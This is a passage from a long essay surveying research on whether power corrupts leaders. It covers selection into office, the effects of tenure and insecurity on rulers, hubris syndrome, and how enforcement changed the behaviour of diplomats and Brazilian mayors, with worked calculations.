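The close-election studies largely rule out selection as the explanation for the gap between winners and losers. The study of congressional leaders compares their trades with those of matched peers and with their own earlier trades, which is weaker evidence against selection.

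What remains could be due to greater opportunity, lost checks or a change in the person. Like the restaurant manager's promotion, an election gives the winner much more to gain. It may also lower the chance of being caught, and years of deference may weaken the winner's conscience. We can't tell these causes apart by studying politicians' wealth, because each would lead more of them to take the money.

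Some of the patterns fit opportunity and lost checks better than a change in character. If sitting in Congress made men dishonest, the congressmen of the 1850s and 1870s should have enriched themselves at least a little too. Congressmen seem to have done so only during the Civil War, when there was a great deal of money around and few people were looking. Because the war changed both at once, we can't separate the effect of opportunity from that of lost checks. Modern leaders' returns also depended on whether their party controlled the chamber, which affects what a leader knows and can do but seems unlikely to affect their character.

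The Italian results look more like change, because things got worse the longer a mayor served. But Coviello and Gagliarducci show with a simple model that this could happen even if nobody changed. Suppose that some mayors and some firms are willing to collude from the start, but can't recognise one another, and that a mayor gets to know one new firm each term. If a share s of firms is willing, the chance that a willing mayor has found a partner after n terms is

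1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If s is 20 per cent, the result is 20 per cent after one term, 36 per cent after two and 49 per cent after three. Corruption rises with each term although no mayor has become less honest. Something similar may be happening in India, where Bastos notes that experienced politicians gained about 12 per cent a year while newcomers gained nothing or lost money.

This evidence doesn't rule out that holding office changes people's sense of right and wrong. After the Wisconsin scandal, the assemblyman George W. Parker said that the railway's money could "in no way be considered or regarded as a bribe", partly because the legislators received it after they had voted. Perhaps he came to believe this while in office, in which case he had changed. Or perhaps he would have reasoned the same way about a free dinner years earlier. He may also just have been making excuses.

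A better test would follow leaders who step down but stay in Congress. If promotion only gave them better information, their returns should fall to their peers' level once they stop getting it. If promotion made them greedier, they should keep exploiting the opportunities open to any member more than members who never led do.

All these studies also measure little besides money. Querubin and Snyder point out that a politician might instead use power to persecute enemies or push an ideology, without getting any richer. So a politician whose wealth barely changes in office may still have been corrupted in other ways.

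When forecasting, it is safest to apply these results to the office rather than the person. Someone who takes over a large budget that must be spent quickly, while the press is busy with other stories, is more likely to misuse it, even if their record is clean.

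## Do rulers get worse the longer they rule?

Presidents, kings and dictators hold far more power than mayors or congressmen, so if power corrupts, it should corrupt them most. But there are few of them, and a country's fortunes depend on oil prices and harvests as well as on its ruler. So researchers first had to find out whether a ruler's qualities make a measurable difference.

### When a ruler dies by chance

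Countries often change leaders because of the state of the economy, for instance when a slump leads to a coup, so a change in growth after an ordinary change of leader is weak evidence of the leaders' own effect. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore studied leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of these deaths is unrelated to the economy. They found 57 usable deaths between 1945 and 2000, and compared average growth in the five years before each death with average growth in the five years after.

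If leaders didn't matter, growth would change no more around these deaths than at other times. Jones and Olken measured this with a ratio, J, of the actual variance in the changes to the variance that chance would produce:

J = 1 + θ²T(1 − ρ)/σ²

Here θ is the extra growth from a leader one standard deviation better than average, T is the number of years on each side of the death, σ is the usual yearly fluctuation in growth, and ρ is how closely successive leaders resemble each other. J was 1.31. With T at 5, σ at 6 percentage points and ρ at 0, θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year. This is a large effect, since a country that grows at 3.5 per cent a year rather than 2 per cent is about 16 per cent richer after a decade.

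The effect came from the autocracies. J was 1.62 for the 29 autocrats and 1.00, the value expected by chance, for the 22 democratic leaders. The effect was strongest for nine autocrats who ruled without political parties. Jones and Olken could not detect an effect for the 15 whose countries had parties, but both groups are very small.

These results show that autocrats differ from one another, which is a separate claim from Acton's. If power made autocrats worse over time, a new successor should usually do better than the ruler who died. China grew much faster after Mao Zedong's death, at 5.9 per cent a year compared with 1.7 per cent under him, but on average growth rose by only 0.4 percentage points after an autocrat died. It fell by 0.5 points after a democrat died, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Jones and Olken's 2003 draft of *Do Leaders Matter?*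 reported a substantial improvement after autocrats' deaths, so that result evidently depended on details of the data or method.

Jones and Olken also tested Acton's claim by checking whether growth improved more after the death of a leader who had ruled for longer. It did not, in autocracies or elsewhere. Chance alone moves the difference between two five-year averages by about 3.8 points, and the leaders' time in office had a standard deviation of about 12 years. With 57 deaths, the standard error on the effect of each extra year would be roughly 0.05 points. The test would therefore usually have detected a decline in growth of 0.13 points for each year in office if it happened everywhere, but could easily have missed one that happened only in autocracies. It would also miss damage that outlasts the ruler, because a successor who inherits a ruined civil service may do no better for years.

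The method does not work for judging individuals either. *Leader Value Added*, a study that estimates the contribution of every national leader since 1950, points out that earlier studies showed that leaders matter in general, but not what any particular leader contributed.

### Kings chosen by birth

Hereditary monarchs are useful to researchers because nobody selected them for ambition or ruthlessness. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) studied 339 European monarchs from 13 states between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. They started with the grades that Frederick Adams Woods, an early twentieth-century historian, gave each monarch for ability. Woods may have graded monarchs generously when their states did well, so Ottinger and Voigtländer used inbreeding as a source of chance variation in ability. Royal families married their relatives for centuries without knowing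 that this harmed their children. Carlos II of Spain, whose parents were uncle and niece, was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister.

Using only the differences in ability that inbreeding predicted, Ottinger and Voigtländer estimated that a monarch one standard deviation more able than average enlarged the state's territory by 16 per cent and its urban population by 14 per cent. They then separated monarchs by whether parliaments or other institutions had placed substantial limits on royal power five to ten years before the reign began:

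| Effect of one standard deviation more ability | Few limits on the monarch | Substantial limits |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | +14% | about -4% |
| Urban population | +16% | about -7% |

The figures for limited monarchs are indistinguishable from zero. The statistical test behind this comparison is weaker than the one for monarchs as a whole, but a different measure, how often parliaments met, gave the same pattern. In England, the link between the monarch's ability and the state's fortunes disappeared after 1600, as Parliament grew stronger.

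This is evidence about ability rather than corruption, and territory is an odd measure of good government, since one country's gains may be its neighbours' losses. Still, it supports the idea that discretion magnifies whatever qualities a ruler already has. A strong parliament limits both the harm a foolish king can do and the good a gifted one can do. Jones and Olken similarly suggest that democratic institutions might have prevented Robert Mugabe's disastrous policies in Zimbabwe but might also have stopped Deng Xiaoping's successful ones in China.

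In the study of monarchs, abler rulers fought fewer foreign wars and won a larger share of their battles. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in conflict after a leader's death, but they note that wars are rare enough for their sample to miss an effect.

### Growth and years in office

Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012), in *The Dictator Effect*, followed 58 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009. After allowing for investment, schooling and other influences, they found that annual growth was 0.13 percentage points lower for each extra year a ruler had been in office. At that rate, growth would be 2.6 points lower in a ruler's twentieth year, in a sample where the average country grew by only 1.6 per cent a year. Inflation also rose and political institutions deteriorated the longer rulers stayed.

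The pattern didn't hold everywhere. Long rule made no clear difference in oil-producing countries or in states with a long history of government, and the pattern was weaker when Papaioannou and van Zanden added Latin America. They had expected it to be strongest under military rulers and monarchs, because power there is personal, but it was strongest in single-party states. That counts against any simple account in which personal power does the damage, though they also cite work by Eric Chang and Miriam Golden that found more corruption in personal dictatorships and monarchies than in military or single-party regimes.

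Rulers who last differ from those who don't, and this can create a false appearance of decline or hide a real one. Suppose half of all rulers produce growth of 3 per cent, half produce 1 per cent, and none of them ever changes. If half of the bad rulers and a fifth of the good ones lose power in each five-year period, average growth among the survivors rises from 2 to 2.4 per cent after ten years, and rulers seem to improve with experience. If the two rates are swapped, perhaps because bad rulers are more willing to shoot protesters, average growth falls to about 1.6 per cent and rulers seem to get worse.

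Papaioannou and van Zanden compare each country with itself at other times, which removes lasting differences between countries but not differences between one country's rulers. Rulers' first years can also look good because slumps make coups more likely, so many new rulers arrive when the economy is about to recover anyway. Part of the later decline could be the end of that recovery.

Even a real decline could have several causes. In 2012 Papaioannou and van Zanden suggested that an ageing ruler cares less about the future, or that his subordinates stop telling him the truth. Their 2014 paper, *The dictator effect*, kept the explanation about subordinates but replaced the one about ageing with a change in the ruler's personality after repeated success. The growth figures fit all of these explanations. They also fit a gradual loss of checks on the ruler, as many dictators start out leading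 a team and then remove the colleagues who could stand up to them.

### The hubris syndrome

David Owen, a neurologist and former British foreign secretary, thinks that high office can cause a recognisable change of personality, which he calls the hubris syndrome. In *Hubris syndrome* (2008), he says it is more likely the longer and more completely someone holds power, and that it usually fades once they lose it. He singles out four heads of government from the previous hundred years: David Lloyd George, Margaret Thatcher, George W. Bush and Tony Blair.

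Owen and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson later listed 14 symptoms, which Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, sets out. Nine overlap with existing diagnoses, mainly narcissistic personality disorder. The other five are:

- identifying oneself with the nation, so that its interests and one's own seem the same
- speaking of oneself in the third person or as "we"
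- an unshakeable belief that a court will vindicate one
- restlessness, recklessness and impulsiveness
- being so sure of the moral rightness of a plan that its cost and practicality seem unimportant

A leader qualifies with at least three of the 14 symptoms, including at least one of these five. That is a low bar. If a hostile biographer could find evidence of each symptom in a fifth of ordinary leaders, and the symptoms occurred independently, about 47 per cent of ordinary leaders would meet the criteria. Owen picked out only four people in a century, so he must have applied the criteria much more strictly than this, but they don't specify how strict another observer should be.

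Selten, a psychiatrist who wants the syndrome recognised, proposes a shorter definition, in which a leader who has gained great power or success becomes grandiose and also becomes irresponsible, impulsive, reckless or unable to plan. Selten acknowledges that leaders with the syndrome won't sit for interviews, so nobody has shown in the usual way that two psychiatrists would agree on who has it. Selten also knew of no systematic study of its course. Owen says that it usually fades after the leader leaves office, but Selten says that anecdotes suggest the lack of self-criticism often persists. Symptoms that outlasted the job would be better evidence that the person had changed than symptoms that faded.

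Some researchers look for signs of hubris in leaders' speeches. According to Selten, leaders whom researchers regard as hubristic say "we" more often relative to "I" than other leaders do. *The Hungarian hubris syndrome* applies speech markers of this kind to Hungarian prime ministers. But a leader may say "we" more often because he speaks for a cabinet, or for a country at war. And if researchers choose the hubristic leaders by reputation, the way those leaders speak may have helped give them that reputation.

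Selten's main evidence that the office causes the change is that openly arrogant people find it hard to win elections, so most leaders with the syndrome must have behaved well beforehand. But a candidate has good reason to hide any contempt for people, and less reason once he has won. A leader who becomes openly arrogant in office may therefore have been changed by power, or may have stopped pretending. Interviews with former colleagues might help to show which, if they took place before he became famous.

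Gerald Russell, a psychiatrist, thought in *Psychiatry and politicians* (2011) that the idea of hubris syndrome appeals to psychiatrists partly because it is new and partly because they enjoy puzzles of classification. He welcomed Lord David Owen's work but thought the description might need "further refinement" before psychiatrists adopted it, as quoted in Owen's *Introduction to the topic of Hubris Syndrome*. Selten nevertheless calls for a worldwide ban on leaders holding power for more than eight years. The good arguments for term limits don't depend on this diagnosis. For a forecaster, the list of symptoms is more useful as warning signs to look for in a leader's recent decisions than as an explanation of them.

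### Fear of losing office

A rival view is that rulers behave badly because they are afraid. Of the 1,184 periods in power in Jones and Olken's data that ended by 2000, 222 ended in the leader's overthrow and another 28 in assassination. A dictator with many victims has more to fear from losing power than a prime minister does, because he may be imprisoned or executed.

Suppose that staying in power is worth V to a ruler and life after office is worth E. He will take a step that raises his chance of staying by Δ, at a personal cost k in risk and conscience, if

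Δ × (V − E) > k

If V is 100 and k is 20, a ruler who can expect a comfortable retirement (E = 60) gains from the step only if it raises his chance of survival by more than 50 percentage points. For a ruler who expects prison or death (E = -100), the threshold is 10 points. The second ruler may order a massacre or start a war that the first would refuse, even though his conscience is no weaker and his enjoyment of power no greater.

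The political scientists Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans tested the part of this theory about war in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), using more than 80 years of international conflicts. They found that leaders who risked removal by force were more likely to start a conflict, but leaders who risked only an ordinary loss of office were not. This fits the theory, but cruel or reckless rulers also make enemies, so misrule may also cause some of the insecurity.

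Repression can also make a ruler more fearful. The economist Ronald Wintrobe, whose argument Papaioannou and van Zanden summarise, calls this the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less he can tell who is loyal, because everybody claims to be. He may respond with more repression, which makes people hide their views even more carefully. So fear among his advisers can make a leader both too confident about his projects and too suspicious of his friends.

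Fear explains less well why rulers should get worse with time. In Papaioannou and van Zanden's data, about 89 per cent of rulers survived each year in office, whether they were new or long established. If the danger doesn't grow, it can't easily explain why rulers would keep getting worse. But a long-serving ruler has usually accumulated more victims and more stolen money, so he may have more to fear from the same chance of losing office. The risk to each ruler may also rise even though the average stays flat. If weak rulers fall early, the average risk among the survivors should drop, so a flat average suggests that individual risk may be rising.

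### Olson's bandit

The economist Mancur Olson argued that security makes rulers better, for selfish reasons. A roving bandit, who robs a village and moves on, takes everything. A stationary bandit, who controls the village and expects to stay, ends up with more by taking only part of the harvest, so that people keep planting, and by paying for roads and order, which give him more to tax. Olson and Martin McGuire later showed mathematically that above a certain tax rate people produce so much less that the ruler's own income falls, so even a greedy ruler has reason to limit what he takes.

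The argument depends on his expecting to stay. Suppose that restraint brings him m a year, plunder brings him h once and nothing afterwards, and his chance of surviving each year is s. Restraint pays if

m/(1 − s) > h

If a ruler has an 89 per cent chance of staying in power each year, which is Papaioannou and van Zanden's figure, plunder is worthwhile only if it brings in more than nine years' ordinary income. They point out that high interest rates in Africa shorten everyone's time horizons. At an interest rate of 20 per cent, the threshold falls to just under four years' income.

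Some evidence supports Olson. Ottinger and Voigtländer cite research by Timothy Besley and Marta Reynal-Querol which found that, where rulers faced few constraints, economies grew faster under hereditary rulers than under others. Besley and Reynal-Querol's explanation is that a king who expects his son to succeed him cares about the distant future. Jones and Olken cite a study, co-written by Olson, which found that property and contract rights tend to improve the longer an autocrat rules. That conflicts with the pattern in Africa and the Near East, although property rights can improve while growth slows.

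But the arithmetic also creates a difficulty for Olson, because if the average ruler in Africa and the Near East already had a good enough chance of survival to make restraint worthwhile, insecurity can't be the whole reason for poor government there. One reply is that such rulers don't know what their policies are doing because nobody dares to tell them. Another is that a ruler wants to keep power as well as money, and prosperous subjects may be better able to organise against him. Olson's argument also assumes that the ruler depends on his subjects' work, whereas one who lives on oil revenue can neglect them and lose little.

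Not all rulers want money, either. Mao ruled for 27 years and forced peasants into collective farms out of ideological conviction, which made China poorer. Fear probably played a larger part in the Cultural Revolution, which he launched partly against rivals in his own party. Olson's argument applies to greedy rulers, and it shows only that security makes them treat their subjects as a valuable asset. It doesn't support the stronger claim that perfectly secure power improves people's character.

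Offering a dictator immunity or a safe exile raises E, which makes him less likely to kill people to stay in power, but it also leads the next ruler to expect that he can steal and kill without being punished. A forecaster should therefore find out what a ruler expects to happen to him when he leaves office, and be especially wary when a promise of safety that he was relying on has just collapsed.

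## Are the people who gain power different to begin with?

A ruler who behaves badly may have been that sort of person before gaining power. Selection can produce such rulers at three stages. First, some people want power more than others do. Then voters, bosses or armed supporters choose among those who want it. Finally, some of those chosen keep power longer than others. A harmful trait can become more common at one stage and rarer at the next, so evidence about students who want government jobs isn't enough to tell us what presidents are like.

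### Who wants the job

Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, tested 669 final-year students in Bangalore. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private and reported the results, earning more for higher totals. Nobody could prove that any one student had lied, but 34 per cent reported at least 173 points, a total an honest student would reach only about one time in a hundred. Students with above-median totals were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job. Students who kept more money for themselves instead of giving it to charity were also keener on government work.

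To test whether cheating at dice predicts corruption, Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses whose attendance other researchers had checked at random over two years. Nurses with above-median totals were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be fraudulently absent. A nurse's total did not predict whether the doctor at the same clinic turned up, so the link isn't just due to some clinics being lax.

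Danish students showed the opposite pattern. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, had 862 students of law, economics and political science think of a number from 1 to 6, watch a die roll on screen, and then report the number they had thought of. A match won money. Since honest players match one time in six, the researchers could estimate how often each student cheated:

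cheat rate = 6/5 × (share of rounds matched − 1/6)

Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers had an estimated cheat rate of 36 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the others, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. On this measure, a student who reported 20 matches in 40 rounds has a cheat rate of 40 per cent.

Pay seems to be part of the reason. Danish private firms pay more than the state, and the students who cared most about wages cheated more. When Barfort and colleagues asked which job students would take at various salaries, they found that higher public pay would attract more dishonest candidates. Good pay may still keep officials honest once they are in the job, by giving them more to lose.

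Corrupt public services don't always attract dishonest people. Transparency International, which campaigns against corruption, rates Russia as more corrupt than India, yet *Self-Selection into Public Service When Corruption is Widespread* (Gans-Morse, Kalgin and colleagues, 2021) found that Moscow students who wanted public jobs cheated less, bribed less and gave more to charity than those heading for private firms. However, students who wanted to join the federal civil service resembled the private-sector group in some ways, and at a regional university the aspiring civil servants bribed less but cheated more. In Ukraine, *Self-Selection into Corrupt Judiciaries* (Gans-Morse, 2022) found that law students hoping to become judges, prosecutors or investigators cheated and bribed more than those planning to work as private lawyers. Perhaps the pattern depends on how much a particular post gives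 its holder to sell, since a prosecutor can drop a case and a museum administrator has little that anyone would pay for.

Gans-Morse and colleagues suggest several explanations for the Russian result. One is that officials become corrupt after they join. Another is that greedy students expect to get richer in business, where they can also bribe officials.

Countries differ in too many ways for such comparisons to show what causes the selection. Brassiolo, Estrada and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Selection into Corruption*, avoided this problem by letting people in a laboratory choose between two contracts for a task, then adding a chance to steal to one of them. The corruptible contract attracted less honest people and put off more honest ones. So a forecaster should expect that a large, poorly guarded budget can attract less honest applicants as well as tempt whoever gets the job.

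### Who gets it

The best data on who wins office come from Sweden, where the army tested nearly all young men at about 18. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, linked the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 to their later political careers. The men took the tests long before they held office, so holding office can't have caused the differences in scores between politicians and other men.

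Mayors scored about 0.7 standard deviations above the average man on both intelligence and leadership, and members of parliament scored about 0.84 above him on intelligence. Candidates who were nominated but not elected scored only slightly above average, so selection grew stronger with rank. Politicians also scored well above their own brothers. On leadership, the gap between politicians and their brothers was 78 per cent as large as the gap between politicians and the whole population, so coming from a good family explains only a small part of politicians' higher leadership scores.

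The leadership score was a psychologist's judgement of qualities such as social maturity and emotional stability, which suggests Swedish parties and voters are not picking unstable men. But the army didn't measure honesty, and ability can let a mayor with bad intentions do more harm.

Narcissism is closer to the traits that worry people. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their importance, want admiration and feel entitled to special treatment. Most of the research is on ordinary people with more or less of this trait, not patients. In *Narcissism and Leadership*, Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015) combined 18 samples totaling 3,131 people and found a correlation of 0.12 between narcissism and being seen by others as a leader, or 0.16 after correcting for imprecise measurement.

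The correlation between narcissism and emerging as a leader was 0.18 when people had known each other for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known each other longer. The ranges of uncertainty around these estimates overlap, but the estimates fit other research in which narcissists charm a group at first and later strike it as arrogant and cold. Grijalva and colleagues also found that narcissists were no more likely than others to emerge as leaders once extraversion was held constant. Extraversion therefore helps to explain the correlation, but groups that choose outgoing people will still end up with more narcissists in charge. Most of the samples were undergraduates, so they are weak evidence about how a board chooses a chief executive.

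Narcissism had practically no correlation with how well leaders did the job (0.03), although narcissists rated their own leadership highly (0.29).

Psychopathy, a mixture of boldness, callousness and lack of guilt, has a weak link with leadership too. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) analysed 92 studies. Credé told Medical Xpress (2018) that people with psychopathic tendencies were "somewhat more likely to become leaders", but that there was no evidence of executive suites full of psychopaths. But in an article for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, Landay and colleagues wrote that organisations fail to screen out men with these tendencies, while women who act in stereotypically male ways are penalised for it.

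### Who lasts

A small advantage in keeping power compounds when people have to survive many rounds of selection. Suppose that 10 per cent of a dictator's officials are ruthless, and that in each purge 80 per cent of the ruthless survive but only 60 per cent of the others do. Each purge multiplies the odds that a survivor is ruthless by 80/60. After five purges the share of ruthless officials has risen from 10 to 32 per cent, although no official's character has changed.

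Althaus and Baumann, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, think that people who are reluctant to betray or murder their rivals are at a serious disadvantage in unstable dictatorships. Where courts and voters hold officials to account, honest people may be more likely to keep power. Barfort and colleagues describe a Danish scandal in which the IT company Atea gave officials trips and discounts to win contracts, and more than ten of the officials were convicted.

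There is little direct evidence on this stage. Hanna and Wang found that nurses with more years in government service reported higher dice totals, which could mean dishonest nurses stay longer, or that years in a corrupt service make people dishonest. Nurses who had been at the same clinic longer reported lower totals, and Hanna and Wang suggest that corrupt staff may be better at getting moved to good postings.

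### How a weak link grows at the top

Correlations of 0.1 or 0.2 are nearly negligible among ordinary people, but they matter more for leaders if the people who reach the top are among the most ambitious.

If ambition and a harmful trait both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, people who are A standard deviations above average in ambition will, on average, be r × A standard deviations above average on the trait. The most ambitious one in a million people average about 4.95 standard deviations above the mean in ambition. If r is 0.16, they average 0.16 × 4.95 = 0.79 standard deviations above the mean on the trait.

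Suppose a person counts as having the trait if they score in the top 1 per cent of the public, at least 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The most ambitious people average 0.79 on this scale, with a standard deviation of 0.99, so the cut-off is (2.33 − 0.79)/0.99 = 1.55 of their standard deviations above their average. About 6 per cent of them score above it, which makes the trait about six times as common among them as among the public, although the correlation is only 0.16.

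The same calculation for other cases gives these shares with the trait, compared with 1 per cent of the public:

| Correlation with ambition | Most ambitious 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 0.16 | 2.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| 0.30 | 5.6% | 8.5% | 18.9% |

These figures are only a guide. The 0.16 comes from research on narcissism and seeming like a leader, because a good estimate for ambition itself is hard to find. Ambition alone also isn't enough to reach the top. If the correlation between ambition and success is 0.5, and the trait affects success only through ambition, the correlation between the trait and success is 0.08, and the last figure in the middle row falls from 6.0 to 2.6 per cent. That figure would be higher if the trait also helped people beat their rivals or stay in office. Bell curves are also least reliable at the extremes,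 where there is too little data to check them.

Even at 6 per cent, 94 of every 100 people at the top don't have the trait, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that any particular leader does. The higher rate matters more for groups. The chance that at least one person in a group of ten has the trait is about 10 per cent for people drawn at random from the public and 46 per cent for these leaders, and one may be enough to matter if each of them can act alone.

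### Does power bring out what is already there?

If people differ before they gain power, power might widen the differences. This is what Sabey meant by comparing power to caffeine. In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles and colleagues (2012) tested the idea using moral identity, which is how central being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity were more likely to act in their own interest when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one were less likely to. DeCelles and colleagues think this is because feeling powerful made people with a strong moral identity more alert to moral issues and people with a weak one less alert to them.

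Mead, Baumeister and colleagues, in *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism*, found a similar split by testosterone level. They measured the hormone in saliva, then told some participants they would be the boss of a group task, with the right to instruct and assess the others and divide the money. They told the rest that everyone would have equal control. Comparing bosses with equals was a good choice, since much research compares the powerful only with the powerless. While waiting for the task, which never took place, participants filled in questionnaires on narcissism and on their willingness to misuse power.

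Among people with high testosterone for their sex, those who expected to be boss felt more entitled and were more willing to misuse power, for instance by taking credit for a subordinate's ideas. Among those with low testosterone, expecting to be boss made practically no difference. The evidence that the two groups differed was weak for entitlement (p = 0.091) and stronger for misuse of power (p = 0.039). The 192 participants in the final analysis reported what they would be willing to do, but had no opportunity to do it.

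The study also makes the research on narcissistic leaders harder to interpret. If power makes some people feel more entitled, narcissism measured in a sitting chief executive is partly a result of the job. The Swedish army tests avoid this problem because people took them before they gained power.

Bendahan and colleagues found that power made honest leaders take more as quickly as it did other leaders, which is evidence against the idea that power amplifies existing traits. The sample was small, but choices about real money deserve more weight than questionnaire answers.

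The two views can look alike in data. Suppose power adds 1 to everyone's log odds of taking money. A 10 per cent chance of taking it becomes 23 per cent, and a 40 per cent chance becomes 64 per cent. The less honest person's chance rises by 24 points and the more honest person's by 13, which looks like amplification even though power changed both people's log odds equally. A uniform effect can't explain everything DeCelles and colleagues reported, because their most moral participants became less selfish with power. But people who have just described themselves as moral may also try harder to behave that way.

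For forecasting, the safer assumption is that people of good character are less corrupt to begin with, but that their character gives them little protection against the effects of power. Whether or not character offers more protection than that, a leader with an honest record is still more likely to behave well than one without.

### Spotting dangerous people in advance

Althaus and Baumann argue that keeping malevolent people out of power would be very valuable. They call people malevolent if they score very high on at least some of four traits: narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends). They point out that Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to have had such traits, and that Khrushchev and Gorbachev shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm. They worry most that such a person might one day control very advanced technology,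 and that nobody could then remove them.

They concede that historians probably look harder for cruelty in leaders who did terrible things and miss it in those who did good. They also accept that extreme ideologies have probably mattered more than any leader's personality. They reply that far fewer people work on personality, and that malevolent people are drawn to violent ideologies anyway. 80,000 Hours, in its careers guide *Risks from malevolent actors*, agrees that the problem could be important but knows of few good ways to work on it.

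These people are hard to identify in practice. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but thought he himself was right to trust Stalin. Questionnaires are easy to fake, and the most dangerous people have the self-control to do it. Althaus and Baumann therefore want tests that candidates can't manipulate, perhaps using brain scans. They admit that such tests would need a lot more science and that a government could use them to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

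Even a good test would make many mistakes. Suppose that 6 per cent of candidates for a top job are malevolent, and that a test catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. Of every 1,000 candidates, it would flag 48 malevolent people and 94 harmless ones, so two in three of those excluded would be harmless. The test would still be useful, because the malevolent share among those who passed would fall from 6 to 1.4 per cent. But if clever candidates learned to fool it and it caught only 20 per cent of the malevolent ones, the share would fall to just 5.4 per cent.

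In Hanna and Wang's study, nurses' answers to direct questions about bribery and success didn't predict who skipped work, but their results on a dice task that never mentioned honesty did. The task would probably stop working as a screening test once applicants knew that their jobs depended on it. It is harder to keep up an act for years than through an interview, and research on narcissists suggests that their charm wears off. So people who have worked with a candidate for years, and no longer depend on them, can judge them better than people who have just met them.

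## How much do checks change what powerful people do?

Screening will always let some dangerous people into power, so it matters a lot how they behave when others can see and punish what they do. The most useful evidence comes from cases where a check suddenly appears, because the people and the temptations stay much the same. If their conduct improves sharply, a lack of checks was a large part of the problem.

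### Diplomats' parking tickets

Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity meant that New York City could not make United Nations diplomats pay parking tickets. In about five years they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, with fines of over $18 million. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used the city's records to compare officials from 149 countries.

In October 2002 the State Department gave the city permission to take away the diplomatic number plates of cars with several unpaid tickets. These are the yearly unpaid tickets per diplomat for a few countries:

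| Country | Under immunity | After enforcement began |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |

Across all countries, unpaid tickets fell by about 98 per cent. Some diplomats may have started paying their fines instead of parking legally, but when Fisman and Miguel counted paid tickets too, the total still fell by more than 96 per cent.

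Even when they had immunity, diplomats from Scandinavia, Canada and Japan had no unpaid parking tickets. Fisman and Miguel put this down to norms that diplomats bring from home. Their estimates imply that a diplomat from a country with Norway's score on a corruption index gets about 80 per cent fewer tickets than one from a country with Nigeria's. The difference doesn't seem to come from richer countries buying more parking spaces, since allowing for national income didn't shrink it. It also held late at night and far from the UN, when few diplomats were working. But the index is a poor guide to any one country. Its simple correlation with tickets was only 0.18, and Kuwait, the worst offender, is rated less corrupt than average.

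Fisman and Miguel found little sign that diplomats from some countries also feared punishment at home. A search of 504 European news outlets found 25 stories, few of them about the home country's own diplomats, and people who broke the rules early didn't leave New York any sooner. Fisman and Miguel accept that this evidence doesn't settle the matter.

So norms could cut violations to about a fifth, and enforcement cut them to about a fiftieth. A person's background is therefore most useful to a forecaster when nobody can punish them. But the stakes were small. Losing one's license plates is a heavy penalty for taking a convenient parking space, and few penalties would seem as heavy to someone who stood to gain a fortune.

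The diplomats' parking violations were also recorded throughout, with the time, street and number plate. For many of them, being recorded made little difference until they faced consequences.

Diplomats also got tickets more often the longer they stayed. Fisman and Miguel put the increase at 8.4 per cent a month, which would multiply tickets by 2.6 in a year. But their table gives the variable as the logarithm of months, which would mean that a diplomat who doubles their time in New York gets only about 6 per cent more tickets. The proportional increase was steepest among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, who started with very few tickets. Immunity may have changed them by wearing down their scruples, or they may just have needed time to learn that nothing happened to people who didn't pay.

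### Mayors who can stand again

Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so only first-term mayors need the voters' approval. In 2003 the federal government began choosing towns by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used the audit reports on 476 towns to measure rigged contracts, diverted funds and inflated invoices. These abuses involved 5.5 per cent of the audited money under first-term mayors and 7.4 per cent under second-term mayors. After allowing for differences between the towns and the mayors, the gap was 2.7 percentage points, or about $55,000 for a typical town.

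Second-term mayors have also had longer to learn how to steal. To allow for this, Ferraz and Finan compared them only with first-term mayors who had held the office before, and the gap was 3.8 points. They also compared towns where the mayor narrowly won a second term with towns where the mayor narrowly lost, and found gaps of 2.8 to 4.7 points, depending on the statistical method, with a lot of uncertainty around each.

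The best evidence that voters made the difference is that first-term and second-term mayors were about equally likely to commit breaches voters were unlikely to notice, such as spending health money on teachers' salaries. But the gap in corruption between the two groups was about 9 points in towns without local media and close to zero in towns with them. This fits less well, because fear of voters should matter most where voters are well informed. Perhaps local journalists restrain every mayor, including those who will never face the voters again, so elections make less difference.

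The gap between first- and second-term mayors also changed over time. Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025), in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, used GPT-4 to extract the findings of 2,197 audits from 2003 to 2015. First-term mayors were less corrupt in 2003 and 2004 and again from 2013, but not from 2005 to 2012. Over the whole period, auditors were 4.7 percentage points less likely to find any corruption under a first-term mayor, but the differences in the number of cases and the share of money were too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4's figures for the share of money correlated only moderately with those of human coders (about 0.45), but the human coders didn't agree closely with each other either. The gap also fades after 2004 in one of the human-coded datasets.

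Dahis and colleagues think that prosecutions are part of the reason, because the threat of being voted out adds little when every mayor already risks prosecution. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to be prosecuted within five years than those elected in 2000, but the risk fell sharply for those elected in 2012.

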